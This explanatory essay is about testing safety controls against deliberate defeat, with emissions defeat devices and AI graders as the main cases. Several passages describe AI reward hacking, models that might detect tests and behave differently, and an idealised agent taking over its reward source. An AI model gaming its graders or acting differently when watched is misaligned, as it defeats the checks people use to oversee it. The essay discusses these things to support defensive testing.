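# Testing AI safety controls against the ways they could be defeated

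## What it means to test a control against its own defeat

A safety control is any rule, check or mechanism that people use to keep a system's behaviour within limits. Examples include speed cameras, tax audits and the programs that grade an AI model's work while it trains. Most testing of controls looks for faults. To test a control against defeat, the tester instead takes the place of the controlled party (the person, company or AI system whose behaviour the control limits) and looks for a way around the control. This kind of testing is old in cryptography and fairly new in AI.

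For example, in the early 2000s the government rated English hospitals partly on the share of patients who spent less than four hours in the accident and emergency department. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because time in an ambulance did not count. Meanwhile, those ambulances could not answer other calls. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), which describes this sort of result as "hitting the target and missing the point", cites a fatal case.

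The target also did some good. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent over four hours in the department; by the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 per cent, and auditors found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But it is unclear how much of the improvement was real. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96 per cent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Poor record-keeping may explain part of that gap. Bevan and Hood could not measure the extent of gaming, because nobody audited it systematically and much of the data came from the institutions being assessed.

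The principle that would have helped is to test each control against the party that gains by getting round it. Here that means imagining, before the target takes effect, that you are a hospital manager whose rating depends on it, and working out the easiest way to produce the required number.

### Random failure and failure that someone looks for

Fault testing measures how often a control fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Parts wear out and operators mistype regardless of how the control works. Circumvention testing measures what happens when someone deliberately looks for a way to make the control fail. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors, with Satan's computer, which has an intelligent adversary inside who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

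A low fault rate on random inputs is not enough to protect a control against someone searching for its faults. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000. That is an excellent rate if bad answers turn up at random. But if someone submits 50,000 different bad answers, guessing blindly, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 99.3 per cent. A searcher who learns from near misses will need fewer tries. Once searchers find an answer that works, they will keep submitting it, and the grader will fail nearly every time. The rate of one in 10,000 no longer applies because it was an average over a particular mix of answers, which the search has changed.

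Some flaws never show up in ordinary use at all, however long the test runs. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, collected examples from cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. These run to between two and five messages, so one might expect people to get them right. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, Alice signs a temporary key, encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it, and sends it to him. When everyone is honest this works every time. But nothing in the signed part names Bob. He can take off the outer encryption, put on a new layer addressed to Charlie, and pass himself off to Charlie as Alice. No quantity of honest traffic would have exposed this, and nobody noticed it for twelve years. Another protocol had a comparable flaw for seventeen. (Needham had co-written that one.)

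Security agencies ran into the same problem when they borrowed their methods from the study of floods and earthquakes. A common formula multiplies threat (how likely the event is) by vulnerability (how likely it is to do damage) by consequence (how bad the damage would be). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains why this fails for terrorism. Multiplying the terms is valid only if they are independent, and an intelligent adversary picks targets where vulnerability and consequence are high. Building codes don't change the likelihood of an earthquake, but strengthening one target changes the threat to the others.

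An analysis that ignores the adversary's ability to switch targets or methods will therefore overstate what a defence achieves. The National Research Council adds that such an analysis can also understate the defence's effect by leaving out the attackers it deters. The council advised the department to consider alternatives to fixed probabilities for an adversary's decisions, such as models from game theory. It also admitted that nobody had yet developed fully game-theoretic methods for problems of realistic complexity, and that some experts still defend ordinary probabilities for tightly constrained scenarios. The case against applying a fault rate to an adversary is therefore strong, but it is much less clear what should replace it. In practice, a good part of the replacement is having somebody try to defeat the control.

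### Stated criterion, intended purpose, and two kinds of defeat

Every control has a stated criterion, which is what it measures or forbids, and an intended purpose, which is what people want it to achieve. For the hospitals, the criterion was that patients spend under four hours in the department, and the purpose was prompt care.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) draws this distinction for tests of AI models and opens with a case from April 2025. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama-4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models by head-to-head comparison, and the entry briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public. The criterion was doing well in the comparisons, but the purpose was presumably to tell people how good the models available to them were. LMArena later said that Meta's interpretation of the submission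 policy had not matched its expectations, and revised the policy.

Lawful defeat means complying with a rule as written while frustrating its purpose. For example, in October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain thresholds, including one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia and other designers then legally developed chips below the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, believed such chips could be nearly as useful for training AI models as the restricted ones. In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect threshold and added one for performance density, with the stated aim of preventing "future workarounds".

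Technical defeat means disabling, deceiving or tampering with the control itself. This happened in the health service too. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" slower response times to bring them under the limit. The altered times show up on a graph as a spike at eight minutes, where the numbers should tail off smoothly.

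An attacker can defeat a control technically without breaking its strongest part. Anderson and Needham report that one large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that cash machines could check it offline. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other customer's money. The encryption was sound, but nothing tied the PIN to the account.

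The main reason to distinguish the two kinds of defeat is that they call for different repairs. Lawful defeat needs a better criterion. Guarding the ambulance services' records more closely would not have helped the patients in the queue outside the hospital, because those records may have been accurate.

### The controls on AI systems

Three kinds of control on AI systems matter most here. A verifier is a program that checks an AI agent's work and gives a pass, a fail or a score. For a coding task, it might run a set of tests on the code. A reward model is a model trained to score another model's outputs during training, so that the other model learns to favour outputs that score well. It stands in for human judgement where no program can check the answer, as with the quality of an essay. A monitor is a person or program that reviews a system's activity and flags what looks harmful.

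When a model is trained with a reward, it makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The purpose behind the score influences this adjustment only through the score itself.

Each of these controls has the same kind of gap as in the hospital example. Code can pass its tests without working, a wrong answer can score well with the reward model, and a monitor can miss harm and raise no alert. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

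### Kerckhoffs, Holmes and Goodhart

The habit of looking at a control from an attacker's point of view is much older than AI. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire*. The famous second requirement is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key, which correspondents should be able to change at will. Even without treachery, the enemy may capture a code book in any engagement if enough officers carry one.

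Kerckhoffs also describes what was, in effect, an accidental circumvention test. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the official responsible for ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to decipher the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded in a few hours. Applied to AI controls, Kerckhoffs's rule means testing on the assumption that the controlled party knows how the control works. A grader that holds up only because nobody has read its code fails under that assumption.

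The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes applied a version of this idea to law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He told his audience that to know the law and nothing else, they must "look at it as a bad man". The bad man doesn't care about the morality behind a rule and wants to know only what the courts will do to him. To him, a fine and a tax on the same act look much the same. Holmes denied that this was cynicism, and he thought that practicing law tends to make people good citizens. He used the bad man's view only to see exactly what a rule does, apart from the good intentions readers attribute to it.

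Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions and commit fallacies. Luban may well be right about the nature of law, but his criticism matters little to a tester, because the bad man can still be the right person to read a draft rule even if he is a poor legal philosopher.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

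The regressional variant affects every inexact measure, because noise alone is enough to cause it. Such a measure can be written as M = G + noise, where G is the real goal. Picking cases with high M favors both high G and noise that happens to be high. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case that scores ten points above average on M is on average only five points above average on G.

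In the extremal variant, selecting on a measure leads to cases where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so anyone who uses ordinary days to learn how readings relate to wind damage will underestimate the damage in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this variant as the harder one to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

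The causal variant occurs when acting on a model changes the conditions the model assumed. For example, building enough windmills changes the wind patterns assumed when choosing their sites. In the adversarial variant, another agent causes the failure while pursuing its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money.

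El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. Long tails make a bad outcome more likely because, intuitively, if huge errors in the measure are not very rare, the highest scores will mostly be huge errors. An average error rate doesn't show how common huge errors are, which is one more reason for a tester to examine the top scores.

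### Does this assume that the machine is malicious?

Ciphers have enemies who want to break them, and Holmes looked at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man." But nobody needs to assume that a model in training wants to cheat anyone, so treating it as an opponent can look like a category mistake or science fiction.

But the regressional and extremal variants involve no opponent. They need only selection on an imperfect measure, and training selects on a measure many times over. If the model happens on outputs that score well without doing the task, training will make them more common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, report that reward hacking emerges spontaneously in the most advanced models, and that agents settle on the easiest path to a high score whether or not it involves solving the problem. They still want benchmark designers to adopt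 an adversarial mindset. The essay *AI safety mindset* illustrates the point with an idealised agent whose only aim is reward. Such an agent would take over the source of its reward if it could, and this would not be a malfunction, because its design specifies only that it maximise reward.

The definitions also don't need to refer to motive. Ferrara defines defeat by a model's inputs and outputs, partly so that the same test covers behaviour that someone engineered and behaviour that emerged in training. Holmes had noticed something similar in the law of civil wrongs, where "malice" had come to mean only that the conduct plainly tended to cause harm, whatever the motive.

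Motive still matters for other things, such as assigning blame or guessing what a system will do next. A searcher that understands the control will also find gaps that blind selection would miss, so the tester has to search harder. But in every case the tester looks for behaviour that meets the criterion without serving its purpose, or that interferes with the control directly. Because the test is the same whatever the motive, finding such behaviour is not evidence of ill will.

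### The order of work

The work starts with a plan that names who would gain from a defeat, the routes open to them, and the testers who will play their part. The testers then attack each layer separately, because a good monitor can hide a broken verifier until the monitor misses something. Next they compare behaviour under test with behaviour in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory emissions tests because software recognised the test, and a model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave differently during tests.

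Testers can use these results to judge the control by how often deliberate attempts to defeat it succeed and how much honest work it still accepts. The second measure matters because a grader that rejects everything is very hard to fool but accepts no honest work. After the control is repaired, the testers attack it again, since whoever was looking for the old gap will now look for a new one. Wang and colleagues therefore run their benchmark auditor as a loop, sending each patch straight back to the attacker.

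## How vehicle emissions rules were rewritten to expect cheating

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States or the European Union, a regulator has to approve its emissions. For decades, regulators based that approval on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The stated criterion was the pollution measured in this test, though the purpose was cleaner air on real roads.

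Carmakers knew the test schedule to the second and had a reason to exploit it. Cutting nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at the centre of most diesel cases, tends to use more fuel, wear the engine or require extra equipment. A car that cleaned its exhaust properly only during the test would pass, and its maker or owner would save money the rest of the time. US regulators have been writing rules against this since the 1970s, but manufacturers still evaded them on a very large scale, first with truck engines and then with cars.

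### The American definition, clause by clause

*Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) sets out the legal definition of a defeat device, which is more careful than the everyday sense of anything meant to get round an emissions test. The definition starts with the "auxiliary emission control device", which is any element of design that senses some parameter in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off any part of the emission control system. Such a device counts as a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal driving, unless one of four exceptions applies.

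When the drafters wrote "any element of design," they were thinking of metal switches. One of the parameters they listed is manifold vacuum, which mechanical controls of the period relied on, and in 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a complaint about undisclosed temperature-sensing switches. The wording also covers software because it describes what the device does without specifying how it is made.

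The list of parameters includes temperature, road speed, engine speed, gear, manifold vacuum and "any other parameter". Without those last words, a maker could have used a signal that nobody had thought to list, such as the angle of the steering wheel. The definition also includes "modulating" and "delaying", because a maker might leave the controls running but turn them down, or wait until the test is over. It covers "any part" of the system, so weakening a single valve is enough to meet it.

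The clause about normal driving matters most, and it doesn't mention the test. A regulator only has to show that the device weakens the emissions controls in ordinary use, not that the car recognised a test, that anyone meant to cheat, or even that the car exceeded a limit.

That would also catch some honest engineering, hence the exceptions. A device is allowed if:

- the official test already substantially includes the conditions in which it operates, so that any extra pollution shows up in the result;
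- the vehicle needs it for protection against damage or accident;
- it does no more than starting the engine requires;
- it serves only emergency vehicles, and keeps them from losing power because of a fault in the emission controls or an empty fluid tank.

An engine computer that turns down the pollution controls whenever the air conditioning is on would fit the definition of a defeat device, because it senses a parameter and modulates the controls, and air conditioning is part of normal driving. The maker could try to claim the exception for conditions included in the test, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a test cycle with the air conditioning running. But the car would have to pass that cycle with its controls turned down.

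The exception for protecting the vehicle is much looser. Many emission controls put some strain on an engine, so a manufacturer that wants to turn them down can often argue that doing so prevents damage.

### Listing every device, and testing off the schedule

A ban does little if nobody outside the company can see the software. When a maker applies for US certification, it therefore has to list every auxiliary device on the vehicle, including the harmless ones, with the parameters each senses and controls. If a device weakens the emission controls, the maker also has to justify it in detail and explain why it is not a defeat device. If makers had to declare only their defeat devices, each could decide privately that it had none. Défense Terre's *Strengthening the Regulation of Defeat Devices in the European Union* (2016), a legal note written after the Volkswagen scandal, argues that the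 American approach prevents this.

The maker bears the burden of proof. The EPA can reject a device on the ground that available technology makes it unnecessary, and it has told makers that it will withhold a certificate until it has resolved any doubt. The Clean Air Act also requires makers to supply whatever information the agency reasonably needs to judge compliance. According to Défense Terre, the EPA has prosecuted makers for omitting facts that were not on its list of required disclosures.

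The agency doesn't have to stick to the official test schedule either. For heavy vehicles, *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2000), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows it to test any vehicle or engine under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. If the agency suspects that a design includes a defeat device, the maker must show that the design does not weaken emission control outside the test, and must hand over its calibrations and algorithms for operation "both during and outside" the test procedure.

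### The truck engines of the 1990s

The heavy-vehicle section dates from October 2000 and was written because makers of truck engines had exploited a gap in the laboratory test. The test consisted mostly of city-style driving, with little of the long, steady cruising that trucks do on motorways. Computers took over fuel injection during the 1990s, and makers programmed them to change the injection timing during steady cruising. This saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxides to as much as three times the permitted level.

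In October 1998 the EPA and the Justice Department announced settlements with seven companies, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Mack and Volvo, covering about 1.3 million engines. The settlements cost the companies about a billion dollars in total, most of it for bringing cleaner engines to market early. The total included $83.4 million in civil penalties, then a record for an environmental case. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. Their engines did pass the test, so the companies could see this as lawfully tuning a product to the standard the government had chosen. The government answered that the definition of a defeat device had always covered such programming.

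The settlements also added "not-to-exceed" limits, which the EPA wrote into its general rules in 2000. The older standard applied to average emissions over a known test schedule, so a maker could meet it by being very clean in the parts that counted. The new limits apply within a range of engine speeds and torque (turning force) that covers much of ordinary highway driving. Whenever the engine stays in that range for at least 30 seconds, its average emissions must stay under a cap, initially about 1.25 times the laboratory standard. A tester can drive any route, so the maker cannot know in advance which 30 seconds will count.

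This limit also left a gap. It applied to a stretch of driving only if the engine stayed inside the zone for the full 30 seconds, which engines rarely do in slow traffic, so it missed much city driving. In 2023 the EPA decided to replace the not-to-exceed limits, for engines from model year 2027, with limits on emissions averaged over successive windows, which cover far more driving.

### Volkswagen

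By 2009, US rules broadly banned defeat devices, required disclosure from carmakers, and let regulators test cars outside the standard driving schedule. For about six years, starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US that broke the ban.

The EPA's September 2015 notice of violation described the software as a "switch". The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. In the certification test, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers. When the readings matched the test, the engine computer ran the emission controls in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it used a mode that favoured other kinds of performance. About 500,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines in the US had the software. Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software, more than 8 million of them in Europe.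 A second notice, in November 2015, covered about 85,000 cars with 3.0-litre engines. Their software included a timer set to the length of the official test, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as soon as it ran out.

This was technical defeat because the company used software to cheat on the laboratory test itself, so the test could not catch it. The disclosure duty did not catch it either, because a company willing to install such software is also willing to leave it off the list.

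Road tests exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group for which Muncrief and colleagues wrote, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. It expected to find that American diesels were clean and that Europe could learn from them. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on Californian roads, taking one, a Volkswagen Passat, as far as Seattle. They reported in May 2014 that the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The limit was about 43.5 milligrams per kilometre, so the Jetta emitted roughly 650 to 1,500. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's own laboratory.

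The study tested only three cars and did not say why their emissions were high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The two agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesels for sale until it explained why, and in September 2015 the company admitted to cheating.

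The delay is embarrassing because US regulators had already added road measurement to the rules for truck engines after 1998. They kept testing passenger cars in laboratories, including used cars called in for checks. A week after the first notice of violation, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions to look for defeat devices. Its rules already allowed this.

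The disclosure duty did help once the investigation had begun. Volkswagen at first denied that the software in its 3.0-litre cars was a defeat device, but admitted that it had failed to declare the software as the rules required. A regulator can prove a failure to declare software without proving that the software is a defeat device. The maximum penalty at the time was $37,500 per vehicle, or nearly $19 billion for 500,000 cars.

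### The same words in Europe, without the procedure

The European ban dated from 2007 and used almost the same language. It combined the two layers of the American definition into one and listed three of the four exceptions, leaving out emergency vehicles. Muncrief and colleagues call the differences in wording "minute and immaterial".

The differences lay in how the ban was applied and enforced. The detailed European rules contained no procedure for makers to disclose a defeat device or apply for an exception. They assigned no authority to review such claims and set no criteria for granting or refusing an exception. In practice, a maker could decide for itself that an exception applied and tell nobody. Penalties were up to the member states. When the European Commission asked in late 2015 what those penalties were, 18 of the 28 states gave cursory answers.

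Défense Terre notes that the European application form did ask for measures against air pollution, under a heading that included "other systems", which one could read as covering defeat devices. But the form didn't make clear whether this included software as well as hardware, and regulators often missed strategies that nobody had described to them.

### Volkswagen's defence of its European software

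Volkswagen admitted that its 2.0-litre American cars had defeat devices but argued that its European software was lawful. Two witnesses made its fullest case to a committee of the British House of Commons. According to Muncrief and colleagues, they claimed that European law did not require carmakers to declare software or forbid a car to recognise a test. They also claimed that the exhaust gas recirculation system was not part of the emission control system, so adjusting it during a test did not involve a defeat device. They said the American cars were different because their software also weakened other equipment that clearly was part of the emission control system, and because any undeclared change of engine settings could count as a defeat device in the US.

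The claim about declaring software was roughly right, but it doesn't help. A missing duty to report a device doesn't make the device legal.

Neither the European nor the American text forbids a car from recognising a test. This can be innocent, since a car on rollers often needs a special mode so that its safety systems don't react to wheels that spin while the body stands still. The ban concerns how the car responds, and sensing the test in order to change the emission controls falls within the definition of a defeat device.

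So the defence depends on exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the cylinders. This lowers the combustion temperature, so less nitrogen oxide forms. According to Volkswagen's witnesses, the emission control system of these cars consisted of "an oxidation catalyst and a particulate trap", which deal with carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and soot. Most European diesels of that generation relied on recirculation alone to control nitrogen oxides. On Volkswagen's reading, then, a car subject to a legal limit on nitrogen oxides had no system for controlling them, and the ban on defeat devices did not protect that limit.

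The argument had some basis, because European law defined "emission control system" only in the rules for on-board diagnostics, which check for broken parts. In the US, a 1974 EPA circular had named exhaust gas recirculation as an emission control. Défense Terre argued that the plain meaning was enough, but still recommended a definition covering anything that controls or reduces emissions, directly or indirectly.

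In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a carmaker it called X, which the press identified as Volkswagen. It held that the emission control system includes exhaust gas recirculation, and that software which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device, even if the improvement sometimes occurs in normal driving too. This ruled out the subtler defence that the software reduced emissions in the test without increasing them on the road.

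### The exception for protecting the engine

Other makers relied on the exceptions. Renault said its cars had high emissions on the road because they cut back exhaust gas recirculation below 17 °C and above 35 °C to protect the engine. BMW and Daimler gave similar explanations. When engineers in Bern repeated the official test cycle on the road with a warm BMW, nitrogen oxide emissions rose from 154 to 428 milligrams per kilometre. BMW attributed the increase to the warm restart and an outside temperature of about 10 °C.

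Muncrief and colleagues found these explanations hard to justify on engineering grounds. A running engine sits at about 90 °C whatever the weather, and a device meant to protect it would sense the temperature of the coolant or the exhaust. They also checked how often the supposedly unusual conditions occur, and found that Paris is below 17 °C 83 per cent of the time and London 75 per cent. The American test includes a warm restart after a ten-minute stop, and diesels sold in the United States manage it.

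The court ruled on the exception in July 2022, in three Austrian cases about Volkswagen engines that ran exhaust gas recirculation in full only between 15 and 33 °C. It allowed the exception only where a device is strictly necessary to prevent an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger the driver, and it excluded any device that would have to operate for most of the year. Volkswagen had introduced the temperature window in the update that removed its original switch, and the German authority had approved that update. The repair therefore contained a new defeat device, which a check that only confirmed the old one was gone would have missed.

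### Road tests and Euro 7

European legislators changed the test as well as the ban. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass an emissions test on public roads, carrying portable instruments like those the West Virginia engineers had used. The first binding limit for nitrogen oxides was generous, at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and regulators later tightened it. A 2016 amendment also required carmakers to describe every strategy their software uses to control emissions. Muncrief and colleagues welcomed the draft amendment but noted that it did not tell authorities how to judge these descriptions.

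The newest version of the rules is Euro 7, which has applied to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, except those from small manufacturers. Trucks and buses follow in 2028 and 2029. The most visible new feature is the regulation of tyres and brakes, which Euronews put in its headline, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026), but the changes to the law on cheating are just as large.

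The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) replaces the concept of a "defeat device" with that of a "manipulation device", which is any element of design that makes a vehicle appear compliant when tested although it breaks the rules when driven outside a test. Because the definition now describes a result instead of a mechanism, there is no longer room to argue about which parts belong to the emission control system. The definition also covers falsified data about sensors, fuel or energy use, electric range and battery life. A "manipulation strategy" is defined the same way, with "strategy" in place of "element of design", which presumably stops a maker from arguing that no identifiable part of the car is to blame.

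The new wording may be narrower in one respect. The old ban applied to any device that weakened the controls in normal use, whereas a manipulation device has to result in actual non-compliance. To guard against this, the preamble says authorities should interpret the ban broadly, in line with the court's decisions on defeat devices.

The ban no longer has a list of exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) keeps what remains of them as conditions that a maker has to meet before approval. The maker must document each "auxiliary emission strategy", a departure from the normal controls in particular conditions, and justify it by safety, engine starting, the physical limits of the equipment, or a risk of "sudden and irreparable damage". It must also estimate how much extra pollution the strategy causes and how often it will run. Approval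 requires that the strategy's triggers follow from the technical characteristics of the equipment and not from the limits of the official test. A maker would find that hard to show if its cleaning system weakened just outside the tested temperature range.

A car must signal through its diagnostic port when an auxiliary strategy is running. An independent tester who measures high emissions can then check whether a declared strategy explains them. If none does, the tester has grounds for suspicion without reading any source code. The rules also provide for screening tests and leave the test conditions open to keep them unpredictable. The European Commission adds that approving the paperwork does not prove that a car has no manipulation device.

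The rules define tampering separately, as disabling or modifying the engine, the pollution controls, the odometer or the monitoring systems so that the vehicle no longer complies. The party being controlled in this case is often the owner or a garage. Makers must minimise the weak points that allow tampering and remove any found later, by a software update if necessary. The drafters evidently saw that makers could use this duty as a pretext for locking out independent producers of spare parts, so the rules forbid this unless makers can show that withholding the information is proportionate.

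Finally, each car must have an on-board monitor that records nitrogen oxides and particles, detects emissions of at least 2.5 times the limit, and reports anonymously over the air. This gives regulators data from ordinary driving for whole model lines, though the monitor need not flag a car that emits twice the limit. Other gaps are that signed declarations by the maker replace some approval tests, and that checks on cars in use are not mandatory for vehicle families that sell fewer than 5,000 a year. Euro 7 is only days old, so nobody knows yet how well these measures work.

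### American enforcement in 2026

The US rules have changed less than the government's willingness to enforce them. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that the Justice Department stopped criminal prosecutions over defeat devices in January 2026, and that in July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences.

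*Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists the cases, which involved people other than carmakers. Most had removed pollution controls from diesel vehicles or sold devices for doing so. One man was linked to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices, and the EPA estimated that the resulting pollution was comparable to adding 11 million vehicles. Many of those convicted say they were helping people who could not afford repairs. That may be true of some, and it shows why a rule aimed only at manufacturers would miss much of the problem.

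The regulations still ban defeat devices, and the civil penalties remain in the statute. Will Humble, a former head of Arizona's health department, told Reichley that softer enforcement is a matter of discretion and "doesn't change the rules". A future president could reverse it just as easily. Still, the change in January was large for Holmes's bad man, who cares only about the penalties he is likely to face.

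A July 2026 proposal would go further and alter a control. Modern diesel trucks inject a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and when the tank runs dry the engine loses power until the driver refills it. *Zeldin proposes rolling back Biden-era truck emissions rules* (Merino, 2026) reports that the EPA plans to relax parts of the truck standards and end that loss of power. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), by NRDC and seven other groups, objects that the numerical limit would stay the same while drivers lost their main reason to comply with it. The groups estimate that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38 per cent higher. That estimate comes from opponents of the proposal and depends on the assumed 2 per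 cent. But they are right to ask what a driver with an empty tank would do if the engine kept its power, and they say that the EPA did not try to measure the effect on emissions.

### Four drafting tools

Anyone writing a rule for a controlled party that might look for a way round it can borrow four things from this history.

The rule should ban devices by what they do, in wording that doesn't depend on current technology, and any list of examples should end with a catch-all. It also has to define what it protects, because Volkswagen's defence in Europe relied on the undefined phrase "emission control system". Exceptions should be written as carefully as the ban, and whoever claims one should have to prove that it applies.

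**A duty to disclose** should cover the whole class of devices that could be misused, so that the maker doesn't decide which ones are suspicious. It won't stop a determined liar, but it makes the lie a separate offence that is easier to prove, and it gives testers a declared pattern of behaviour to compare with what they measure.

A good emissions test follows Kerckhoffs's rule that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. The limits and the law are public, and the tester's choice of route, weather and day serves as the key, which changes with each test so that manufacturers can't predict it. This works only if the tester actually varies the conditions, which the EPA had not done with passenger cars.

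**Checks after sale.** A maker can change a car's software after approval, and an owner can remove it, so a certificate describes the vehicle only as it was on the day of the test. Later checks work best when outsiders can run them too. Euro 7 gives recognised third parties the right to do so and requires makers to supply the data they need. The West Virginia engineers who drove to Seattle had no such provisions to rely on.

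## Planning a test: motives, routes and testers

Volkswagen's cheating was discovered partly by luck, because the road tests that exposed it did not begin as a search for cheating. To rely less on luck, the planner of a test writes down what the control should guarantee, who would gain if it failed, which routes they could take to defeat it, and which testers will try those routes in their place. The planner does this before anyone attacks the control.

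### A claim that a test could refute

A tester cannot check the statement that a grader is robust, because no result would contradict it. A testable claim names an outcome that must not happen, the party trying to cause it, and the means that party can use.

American nuclear power plants have based their security on such a claim since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to stop, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covering 2025, defines a "target set" as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. The claim, which a mock attack can disprove, is that attackers within the design basis threat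 cannot disable a complete target set.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends a similar start in its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse. Developers first state which outcomes the safeguards must prevent, whom they must stop, and under what assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan how to keep checking after release, and finally argue that the evidence is enough. The order matters because a developer who writes the requirement after seeing the results can choose one that the results already meet.

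That guidance concerns people who misuse a model, but the same form works when the model itself is being controlled. For a coding agent graded by automatic tests, the claim might be that at most 1% of passing submissions fail to meet the task's requirements, even after the agent has trained against these tests for the whole planned run. The training condition matters most, because without it the claim could be true only of an untrained agent that has had no chance to find the grader's weak points.

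### Who gains from a defeat

Factory machines show how easy it is to misjudge who would want to defeat a safety control. Many have an interlock, a device that ties the machine's dangerous movements to the position of a guard such as a protective door. Görnemann (2016) explains in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* that an interlock either keeps the machine from starting while the guard is open or stops it when someone opens the guard. The guard protects the operator's hands, so the operator may seem the person least likely to want it disabled.

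Machine operators often disable guards. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 German safety experts and investigated about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, the experts' answers implied that people had permanently or temporarily defeated the protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines.

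DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, carried out between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that 17.2 per cent of machines had safeguards defeated temporarily and 10 per cent permanently, or 27.2 per cent altogether. In wood and metal processing the total was 39.6 per cent. The estimates varied widely and came from people who chose to answer a questionnaire circulated at trade fairs and on social media, so the drop from 37 per cent is weak evidence that the practice declined. Most respondents did think it had declined, however. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes some 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards, but the DGUV survey did not count injuries.

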